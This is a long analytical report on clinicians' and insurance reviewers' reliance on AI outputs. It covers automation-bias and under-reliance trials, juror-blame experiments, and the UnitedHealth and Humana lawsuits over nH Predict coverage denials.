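A faster report doesn't necessarily mean faster care. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), Woznitza, Smith and colleagues switched AI prioritisation on or off at random by day in five English hospital trusts and analysed 93,326 X-rays. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not differ significantly. The researchers think this was probably because the hospitals lacked the capacity to report at once and arrange the next tests. The study is much stronger evidence than a simulation, and it suggests that a queueing model that covers only one step can overstate both the benefit to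 flagged patients and the harm to the rest.

Another approach is to train software on the harm from waiting instead of on the diagnosis. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) describes research by Singh, Gurvich and Van Mieghem in which software assigned each X-ray directly to one of four urgency levels. In a simulation with 112,120 X-rays, this cut the total harm from waiting by more than 30% compared with diagnosing first. The result depends on how much worse a long wait is for one condition than for another. Clinicians ranked the conditions for the study, and a hospital would need someone to be accountable for its own ranking.

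According to the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, queues in which a reading is never interrupted have no exact solution when there are several radiologists, when emergency patients go ahead of others, or when reading times differ between diseases, so they must be simulated. The formulas also assume that the radiologist follows the list and that patients neither give up nor get worse. They measure delay in minutes, not by the harm it does, and an extra hour harms a stroke patient far more than someone with an old rib fracture. These omissions matter more than the arithmetic when patients wait months for surgery.

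### Agreement rate and model influence

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the automated output. A rate of 98% does not by itself show that the model is accurate, as an insurer may claim, or that reviewers approve whatever they see, as a critic may claim.

Model influence is how much more often reviewers reach a given decision when they see the model's output than when they don't. Suppose two insurers each have 1,000 files in which a model recommends ending coverage, and physicians at both end it in 980. At insurer A, physicians would have ended coverage in 970 of those files without seeing the recommendation, so the model's influence is 98% minus 97%, or 1 percentage point. At insurer B, they would have ended it in only 600, so the influence is 38 points. About 380 patients at insurer B lost coverage because a physician saw the recommendation,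 but the signed decisions look the same at both insurers.

Even the very good data from LungIMPACT, the English X-ray trial, do not show how much the software swayed staff. The software and the radiology reports disagreed on 30% of the X-rays. But the researchers randomised only the order of the queue, so the staff who wrote the reports could see the software's findings on every day of the trial. Woznitza and colleagues therefore say they cannot determine what staff would have found without the software.

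To measure how much a model sways reviewers, an insurer can withhold the model's output from them in a random sample of files. A computer has to choose the sample, because reviewers might pick the easy files. With 400 files in each group, the estimate would be 38 points for insurer B, give or take about 5, and 1 point for insurer A, give or take about 2. A few days' work in a large department would be enough to tell the two insurers apart.

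The alternative is a blind first reading. The reviewer records a decision, then sees the output and may change the decision, and the system keeps both versions. Green favours asking for a preliminary judgement because it may improve decisions, but it also identifies the files in which the reviewer switched, whereas random withholding gives only an average. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to, so blind readings may underestimate how much the output influences reviewers when they see it first, as they ordinarily do. An insurer could use random withholding to estimate the usual influence and blind readings to find files worth a second look.

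Neither method shows which decisions were right. The physicians at insurer B might have been too generous on their own, and the model might have corrected them. To find out, someone would have to compare both sets of decisions with what happened to the patients, or with the judgement of an independent panel. Experiments with prepared cases avoid this problem because the researchers already know the right answer.

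Both methods can also miss influence that comes before the review. In the rehabilitation case, hiding the prediction from the physician would probably have changed nothing, because the prediction had already determined the date of the review. The measured influence on the physician could therefore be zero. To measure the earlier influence, the insurer would have to withhold the prediction from the coordinator for a random sample of patients and compare the dates their coverage ended with those of other patients.

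### The reviewers' time budget

An insurer has 10 reviewers, each with 6 hours a day for files, and 6,000 cases arrive each day. The reviewers have 60 hours between them, or 216,000 seconds, which comes to 36 seconds a case. If a real review takes 10 minutes, they can complete 360 in a day, which is 6% of the cases. In general:

largest share reviewed = (reviewers × minutes each) / (cases × minutes per real review)

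The share reaches 6% only if the other cases take no time. If opening and signing each of them takes 5 seconds, it falls to about 5%. The insurer would need 167 reviewers to give every case ten minutes. The physician in the rehabilitation case had much more time, at eight minutes a file, while a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges an average of 1.2 seconds.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a real review. Ten minutes is reasonable for a moderately complex case, though there is no standard. In Thompson and colleagues' Chicago data, trainee radiologists averaged about 12 minutes on a chest scan that showed a clot and 6 minutes on other types of examination. Reading a patient's file is a different task. A simple request for a common drug may need only a minute. At one minute each, the same ten reviewers could examine 60% of the cases.

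An insurer could also reply that approvals need little scrutiny. If only 300 of the 6,000 cases end in denial, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of those and still have about 6 seconds for each of the others. That is a fair defence if the time logs show that reviewers spent ten minutes on each denial. But someone or something has to pick out the 300 before anyone has read them. If the model does that, it determines which patients get a physician's attention, and a patient it wrongly marks for a smaller package of care may be among the 5,700 who get 6 seconds.

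## Experiments on whether reviewers correct a model and who is blamed

Some researchers give clinicians prepared cases and count how often they notice a model's errors. Others describe a harmful medical mistake to members of the public and ask whether the clinician was at fault. The answers indicate what a reviewer risks by departing from the model.

### Clinicians who see wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians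 scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. They also chose the right diagnosis less often (76.1% compared with 90.5%).

Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about 28 points. Automation bias explains only part of that loss, because the comparison group received correct advice. The gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the lack of correct advice, which would also have lowered the score of a physician who never opened ChatGPT.

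An earlier study avoids this problem because it also measured clinicians' accuracy without AI. Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell to 61.7%, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The biased model therefore made them about 11 points less accurate than they were working alone.

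Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger loss the same year, in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the correct score 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong.

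The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experiment used no real AI, so the result measures how people respond to advice with that label. Twelve errors in 40 is also a high rate for a clinical product, but a lower rate might not make radiologists more careful, since they would have fewer chances to become suspicious.

Whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI may not matter much either. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people and told some of them that it came from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), which summarises the study, wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly whatever its supposed source. A physician who defers to a length-of-stay prediction might therefore defer just as readily to a printed table or a coordinator's note. If so, an insurer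 would not restore the physician's judgement just by removing the AI.

### Experience, training and explanations

Experience helped in the mammography study, but even very experienced readers erred in more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. Their accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% in those cases, and moderately experienced readers' fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. Clinical training may help less in judging whether the software works at all. In experiments described by Digital Health Insights, doctors were no better at identifying an AI's classification errors than lay people in an earlier study.

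It is unclear whether training helps. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all taken a course in AI and still lost accuracy, but the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have lost more.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. A radiologist has the whole image on the screen, but the physician in the rehabilitation case was working from a one-page summary and would have had to open the full file or telephone the unit to find out about the stairs.

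Explanations do not always help reviewers correct a model. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, some clinicians also saw highlights on the chest X-ray marking the areas the biased model had relied on. Their accuracy was 63.9%, 2 points higher than without the highlights, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Written explanations did better in one respect, diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, in one of three formats: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers didn't plant errors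 because GPT-4 already made enough for the study. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI, while the other formats brought no clear gain.

When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses gave the top one 80% of the time, while those who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians spot errors, and suggest that a list makes them less likely to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it. The discharge menu that leaves out inpatient rehabilitation would be a larger-scale example of the same problem.

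The conclusion about reasoning is weaker than it looks. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation followed it just 30.6% of the time when it was wrong, so reasoning did better than the list but no better than this simpler format. The percentages also come from very few cases, and not the same ones for each format, because GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases with the list and in 4 with the reasoning. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistake without seeing GPT-4's answer, so these rates measure how often they agreed with it, not how much it influenced them.

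### Tests of remedies

Warning reviewers about particular outputs seems to help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged the assessments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points for the true effect.

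The physicians saw both warnings together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the first one's errors. In the rehabilitation case, three more models given the coordinator's summary would have had no more information about the stairs than the physician did, so the light would probably have been green.

Another remedy is to hide an output that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy, and withholding them recovered part of the loss. But when the software gave no prediction, clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. This happened only among clinicians who were new to AI. Perhaps they took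 the lack of a prediction as reassurance, as a nurse might when a sepsis alert does not sound. The researchers knew which predictions were wrong, but a hospital would have to rely on the software's estimate of its own uncertainty.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared answering before seeing the AI's output, as Green recommends, with answering afterwards. Seventy US clinicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Forty-three gave their own answer first, and 27 saw the AI's analysis first. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered first and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could have been chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis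 first scored 8.9 points higher.

The trial does not show whether answering first protects clinicians from bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors. The AI alone also scored higher on average than either group, so clinicians risked more by rejecting its advice than by accepting it. Still, when clinicians answered first, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52 after they saw the AI's analysis.

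Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician's answer could influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first and the software had received that answer with the case, but only 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. An insurer that uses blind first readings should therefore keep the reviewer's answer from the model, since otherwise the two may agree only because the model has repeated it. Time is another obstacle, as clinicians in both groups averaged more than ten minutes per case and the rehabilitation physician had eight.

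### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

In other experiments, reviewers rely too little on the model. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists assessing chest X-rays used AI predictions and contextual information that the AI did not have. Contextual information improved their performance on average, but AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although the two overlapped.

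The second mistake can make a clinician far too certain. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia, and the X-ray raises them to 4 to 1. The software also gives 4 to 1. If the two used separate evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1. But if both relied on the same shadow in the X-ray, their agreement adds almost nothing, and the odds should stay close to 4 to 1. A radiologist who multiplies them anyway would still arrive at 16 to 1. The rehabilitation physician could have made the same mistake by taking the summary as confirmation of the prediction, since both came from information that the coordinator had selected.

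Underweighting also appears outside radiology. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. The physicians may have gained little partly because they lacked skill in using the model. Everett and colleagues note that poor prompting was one proposed explanation, and their own customised system produced larger gains on the same cases.

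*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The same people made both kinds of mistake, following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets were better at resisting wrong advice but were not correspondingly more willing to follow correct advice. These were not care decisions, and how often each mistake occurs depends partly on how often the advice is right.

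### How over-reliance and under-reliance can both be true

Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 files. A reviewer overrides it in 10 files, replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 8 and correcting an error in 2.

| | Reviewer follows the model | Reviewer departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (90 files) | 82 | 8 |
| Model wrong (10 files) | 8 | 2 |

The reviewer has followed 8 of the model's 10 errors, which would count as severe over-reliance in a trial with planted errors. But the reviewer has also rejected 8 correct outputs, and the final decisions are right in 84 files, compared with 90 if the reviewer had always followed the model. In a study of average performance, this would count as too little trust in the model. Both descriptions are correct, because the reviewer has trouble telling good outputs from bad ones. Advice to trust the model more, or less, would reduce one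 kind of error and increase the other.

The experiments also gave people different reasons to trust the software. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions in a row. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also underweighted AI advice, but they appeared to give it more weight when they believed the AI was more accurate. As another difference, the paper notes that Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists precise probabilities. Adopting a suggested category is easier than combining a probability with one's own judgement.

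Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol later argued for separate roles for humans and AI in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). This approach suits tasks in which the AI has all the relevant information. It suits coverage decisions less well, because the therapist's note is the kind of contextual information that helped the radiologists. Medicare Advantage insurers also cannot legally leave medical necessity denials to software.

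### How often the harm occurs in ordinary use

Trials with planted errors measure what happens when a model is wrong, but not how often it is wrong. In the mammography study, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell by about 60 points when a suggestion was wrong. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the later part of that study, those errors lower overall accuracy by 18 points. If 2% are wrong, they lower it by 1.2 points, and the correct suggestions may well raise it by more than that.

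*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) fits this pattern. It compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI software. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output. Improvements were more common. This is good evidence for using the software, but a low overall rate of harm does not mean that a reviewer will catch the software's error in a particular case, and the reviewer has to answer for that case.

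Evidence from clinics is less alarming than the planted-error trials, but harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of specialists who had received no assessment, which suggests they did not just copy it. But copying would also be hard to detect if the chatbot mostly wrote what a specialist would have written anyway.

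*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined the clinical use of software that detects blood clots in the lung and found that radiologists differed considerably in how they used it. Sometimes a radiologist diagnosed a clot when the software had found none. In 54% of the follow-up scans for those patients, the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no clot. The software may have been right the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot, whereas with prepared cases researchers would know whether there had been a clot.

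### Whom jurors blame

Reviewers may hesitate to depart from a model because they expect to be blamed if it turns out to be right. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors judge physicians who accept or reject an AI's advice. The researchers recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed responses from the 1,356 who remained after comprehension checks and other exclusions. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI system on her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

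In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table gives the average ratings from both studies. Higher numbers mean people found the decision more reasonable.

| Who judged | Standard dose advised, accepted | Standard dose advised, rejected | Unusual dose advised, accepted | Unusual dose advised, rejected |
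|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

In every group, people judged a physician least favourably for rejecting advice to give standard care. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting that advice and giving standard care protected the physician no more than following it. Among US adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. People may have become more aware that AI makes mistakes, but the wording of the question also changed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

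Radiologists face a similar penalty when they miss something that software has found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in the journal *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. In the brain-bleed case, the share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

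| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but jurors were more lenient when they were told the AI's error rate. Bernstein suggests this may be because jurors think of AI as nearly infallible. A hospital that keeps the error rate from its staff therefore also deprives them of a possible defence.

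Radiologists seem to be blamed less for a missed finding if they read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues told 282 people about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with the flag, 52.9% did, close to the figure without any AI in the earlier experiment. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants were responding to how the radiologist had reached the decision. The researchers' interpretation, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, is that jurors may reward a deliberate process. Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC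 (2026), a managed-care publication, that two readings take longer.

### What this means for a reviewer who wants to depart

These percentages give a rough idea of how fear of blame could distort a reviewer's decision. Suppose jurors blame a reviewer 50% of the time for accepting a model's mistake and 75% of the time for rejecting a correct output, and either error would do the same harm. A reviewer who thinks the model is wrong with probability p risks blame of 0.50 × p by accepting the output and 0.75 × (1 − p) by rejecting it. Rejecting it carries less risk of blame only if p is above 60%, although it would be better for the patient once p exceeds 50%. If the reviewer has recorded an independent first reading, the chance of blame for rejecting a correct output falls from 75% to about 53%, which lowers the reviewer's threshold from 60% to about 51%.

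This estimate combines figures from two experiments and assumes that a lawsuit is equally likely either way. It fits the case of the endocrinologist and the falsely flagged cyst. The participants also judged from a short written account, without deliberating or hearing the competing expert witnesses that Tobia and colleagues expect at a real trial. Only a fraction of malpractice suits reach a jury, although expectations about juries affect settlements.

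A coverage reviewer's incentives may be different. In the jury experiments, the physician who departed from the AI harmed the patient. If the rehabilitation physician had wrongly extended coverage against the model, the patient would have received an unnecessary week of therapy and had little reason to sue. By agreeing with the model, the physician risked sending her home to stairs she could not climb. On this reasoning, fear of a patient's lawsuit should make the physician more willing to override the model to extend care.

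Pressure not to correct the software would more likely come from the insurer. The experiments with clinicians tested diagnosis and treatment, and participants could disagree with the software without risking their jobs. A physician reviewing real coverage files might catch fewer errors than the participants did, or might catch the same errors and sign off anyway.

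## Court files, investigations and claims data on insurers' use of algorithms

Patients allege that employees of UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, face discipline or dismissal if they depart from a model's prediction. Their class action, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and no judge or jury has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

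Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes that an algorithm ended Lokken's coverage. The family alleges the same, and UnitedHealth denies it.

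### nH Predict, according to each side

The algorithm is nH Predict, made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to Potter, it compares a patient with a database of about six million earlier patients. Its inputs include diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes its outputs most fully, relying on declarations by company witnesses. For a patient in a skilled nursing facility, the tool estimates the length of stay, the likely improvement in function, the intensity of therapy, the risk of returning to hospital, the help needed after discharge and where similar patients went next.

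In the company's account, two groups of staff handle a stay. About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients who are already in a facility. They collect the facility's records and can approve more days but cannot refuse them. If a coordinator can't establish that the patient still needs the care, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, licensed physicians with eight to twelve weeks of company training. Only a medical director can end coverage, and UnitedHealth states that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

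Coordinators use the tool's forecast, which UnitedHealth says gives them time to arrange home care, order safety equipment or plan other living arrangements before discharge. The company also says coordinators use the tool to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care, although each coordinator has the final say on the schedule.

The patients' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), describe the same arrangement very differently in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*. They allege that the "recommendations" dictate coverage, that UnitedHealth evaluates coordinators directly on how closely they follow the output, and that it disciplines or dismisses staff who deviate. They list ten stays in which coverage ended after roughly 8 to 19 days, and an eleventh case in which the insurer allegedly paid for no care.

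Short stays don't show that a model decided when coverage ended, since a careful physician might also have ended it after two weeks. Comparing each patient's last covered day with the day nH Predict had forecast would be more informative. Some patients' histories are also disputed. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth refused one patient, Frank Perry, a place in acute rehabilitation, but the company says its records show that it approved the request.

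In its 2025 ruling on the case, the court noted that UnitedHealth denied "any use of nH Predict". By February 2026, the company was explaining in detail how coordinators use it. The earlier denial may have referred only to use in coverage decisions, which the company still denies. But its own account of the timing of reviews now matches the rehabilitation example. A medical director could truthfully swear never to have looked at the forecast, even though the forecast was the reason the case came up for review on day 14.

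That admission is far from proof of a hidden override. Someone has to choose a review date, and a coordinator who finds on that date that the patient still needs therapy can approve more days. The forecast would determine the outcome only if something made it hard for the coordinator to approve them.

### The 1% target

The news site STAT reported from internal company documents that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Potter dates the target to 2023. No court has made a finding about this reporting. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide".

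The rehabilitation patient's predicted stay was 17 days, and 1% of that is about four hours. Coverage ends on a whole day, so a coordinator could meet the target for her only by ending coverage on day 17, which would leave no room for the coordinator's own judgment.

The target may instead have applied to a coordinator's average. If a coordinator has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, the total is 850 days and the coordinator can go over by 8.5 days. Keeping one patient for nine extra days would then break the target unless another patient left early.

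A coordinator who ignored the target and ended every stay at the medically right time would usually miss it. Assume that the model is right on average, but that patients' true needs vary around its predictions with a standard deviation of 6 days. The average over 50 patients will then vary around the predicted average with a standard deviation of

6 / √50 = 0.85 days

or 5% of the predicted stay. The chance of landing within 1% is only about 16%. The coordinator would miss the target about five times in six, although neither the coordinator nor the model had done anything wrong. To meet it regularly, the coordinator would have to move patients' end dates towards the forecast, which means cutting short the stays of those who need longer.

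By the same calculation, the standard deviation of the average stay falls to about 0.08 days over 5,000 patients. That average would be within 1% of an accurate model's prediction about 95% of the time, without anyone changing a patient's stay. A company could reasonably use such a target to check its forecasts, so it matters a great deal whether UnitedHealth applied its target to the whole business or to individual employees. InsuranceNewsNet describes a goal for clinical employees, which suggests it applied to individuals, but the performance reviews would be better evidence.

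A target for individuals could also make its own effect hard to detect. If coordinators steer stays towards the forecast, an auditor who later compares predicted stays with actual ones will find a close match, and the forecasts will look accurate. To find out how long patients had needed care, the auditor would have to use another source, such as therapists' notes or what happened to patients after they went home.

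The physician may not know about any of this. UnitedHealth says it can show that it does not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approve or deny. That is a safeguard for the last step, but it doesn't protect the coordinator, who handles the earlier steps.

### What the Minnesota court has ruled

The patients brought seven claims under state law. In a February 2025 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of them because federal Medicare law overrides state law on the same subject. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. The insurer's documents had promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care, and the court could assess, without ruling on Medicare's own standards, whether the company had kept that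 promise.

UnitedHealth had also argued that the patients sued too early. Medicare law normally requires patients to complete four levels of appeal first, and none of these patients had. Judge Tunheim waived the requirement because appealing would be futile if the patients' allegations were true. They alleged that whenever someone won an appeal, UnitedHealth soon issued another denial, and that it paid the few claims that reached the late stages, so no case ever got to the end. At this stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that UnitedHealth did either of these things.

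The allegation matters for accountability as well as procedure. A patient who wins an appeal gets more days of care, but the appeal body does not need to ask why the insurer ended coverage when it did. If the insurer also paid every claim that was about to reach a higher body, it could keep losing individual cases without having to justify how it used the model.

After the ruling, the two sides fought over documents. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, as Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, reported. A magistrate judge refused in September 2025. On 9 March 2026 she ordered the company to hand over a much wider set of records, some of them going back to January 2017. Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage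 denial case*, lists what the order granted and refused:

| UnitedHealth must produce | The court refused |
|---|---|
| Policies and procedures for post-acute claims | The source code of nH Predict and its underlying medical guidelines |
| All documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Broad financial data on the company's businesses |
| Performance reviews and pay records of coordinators and medical directors | All employees' disciplinary records |
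| Records of the naviHealth purchase that concern savings on post-acute care | Internal investigations unrelated to nH Predict or post-acute care |
| Documents on government investigations of its use of AI in claims | |
| Records and members of its internal AI review board | |
| Names of the staff involved in denying coverage to 300 members of the proposed class | |

UnitedHealth had argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. The court rejected that argument, rightly if the question is who determined the outcome. The loss of the source code, which would show how the model arrived at 17 days, probably matters less because the dispute is about what happened to staff who wanted to extend care beyond day 17.

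The refusal of disciplinary records is a more serious gap, although the records might not have settled the matter either. UnitedHealth told the court that it keeps personnel files in at least three systems, that managers' notes are not part of them, and that informal reprimands may not always appear. A search might therefore find no trace of a manager telling a coordinator to stop extending stays. Reviews, pay records and coordinators' testimony are more likely to reveal such an instruction.

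UnitedHealth said it could not collect nearly nine years of records in the three weeks allowed, and the court extended the deadline to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Most of these records may never become public. Such material goes only to the opposing lawyers, though some may emerge in later filings or at trial, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

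### What the patients would have to prove

UnitedHealth could win the contract claims even if the forecast had determined most of the end dates, which is the issue that matters most to patients. Both sides could agree that a physician signed every denial, and the court might decide that the contract promised nothing more. The contract's wording also helps the company, because it promises decisions by clinical staff as well as physicians, and coordinators are clinical staff.

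The patients could also win without showing that a particular person needed more care. Their main theory of damages is that they overpaid, because a policy under which nH Predict replaced the promised review was worth less than the premiums (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On this theory, a member whose coverage ended on the right day could have suffered the same loss as Lokken.

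UnitedHealth responded with a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars customers from suing to challenge a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients' lawyers objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the company to add the defence. The court also gave the patients until 14 October to submit their expert evidence, a month later than the date in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). It had not yet decided whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected members.

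Almost three years had passed by then. In July the lawyers had filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to replace one of the patients, William Hull, with the executors of his estate. A lawsuit can hold an insurer accountable for how it treated a group of people, but it is too slow to help someone whose coverage ends this week.

### The suits against Humana and Cigna

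Members of Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer that used naviHealth, have brought a similar case in Kentucky. They allege that employees could not deviate from nH Predict and that Humana refused patients' requests to see their nH Predict reports. A patient refused a report could appeal the end of coverage only without knowing what had led to it.

In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky allowed part of the case against Humana to continue. Its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) differs from the Minnesota ruling, in which Judge Tunheim concluded that the patients were ultimately complaining about denied benefits, even though they attacked the process. The Kentucky court held that the contract and good-faith claims concerned the process itself. Humana had allegedly sold an individual assessment and delivered an automated one, and members could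 prove that without showing that any denial was wrong. The proposed class even includes people who never asked for care.

The Kentucky ruling treats a genuine human review as something the customer has paid for, which gives an insurer a reason to provide one even when it would not change the result. But like the Minnesota ruling, it is based on the allegations in the complaint, and Humana has not yet had to answer evidence at trial.

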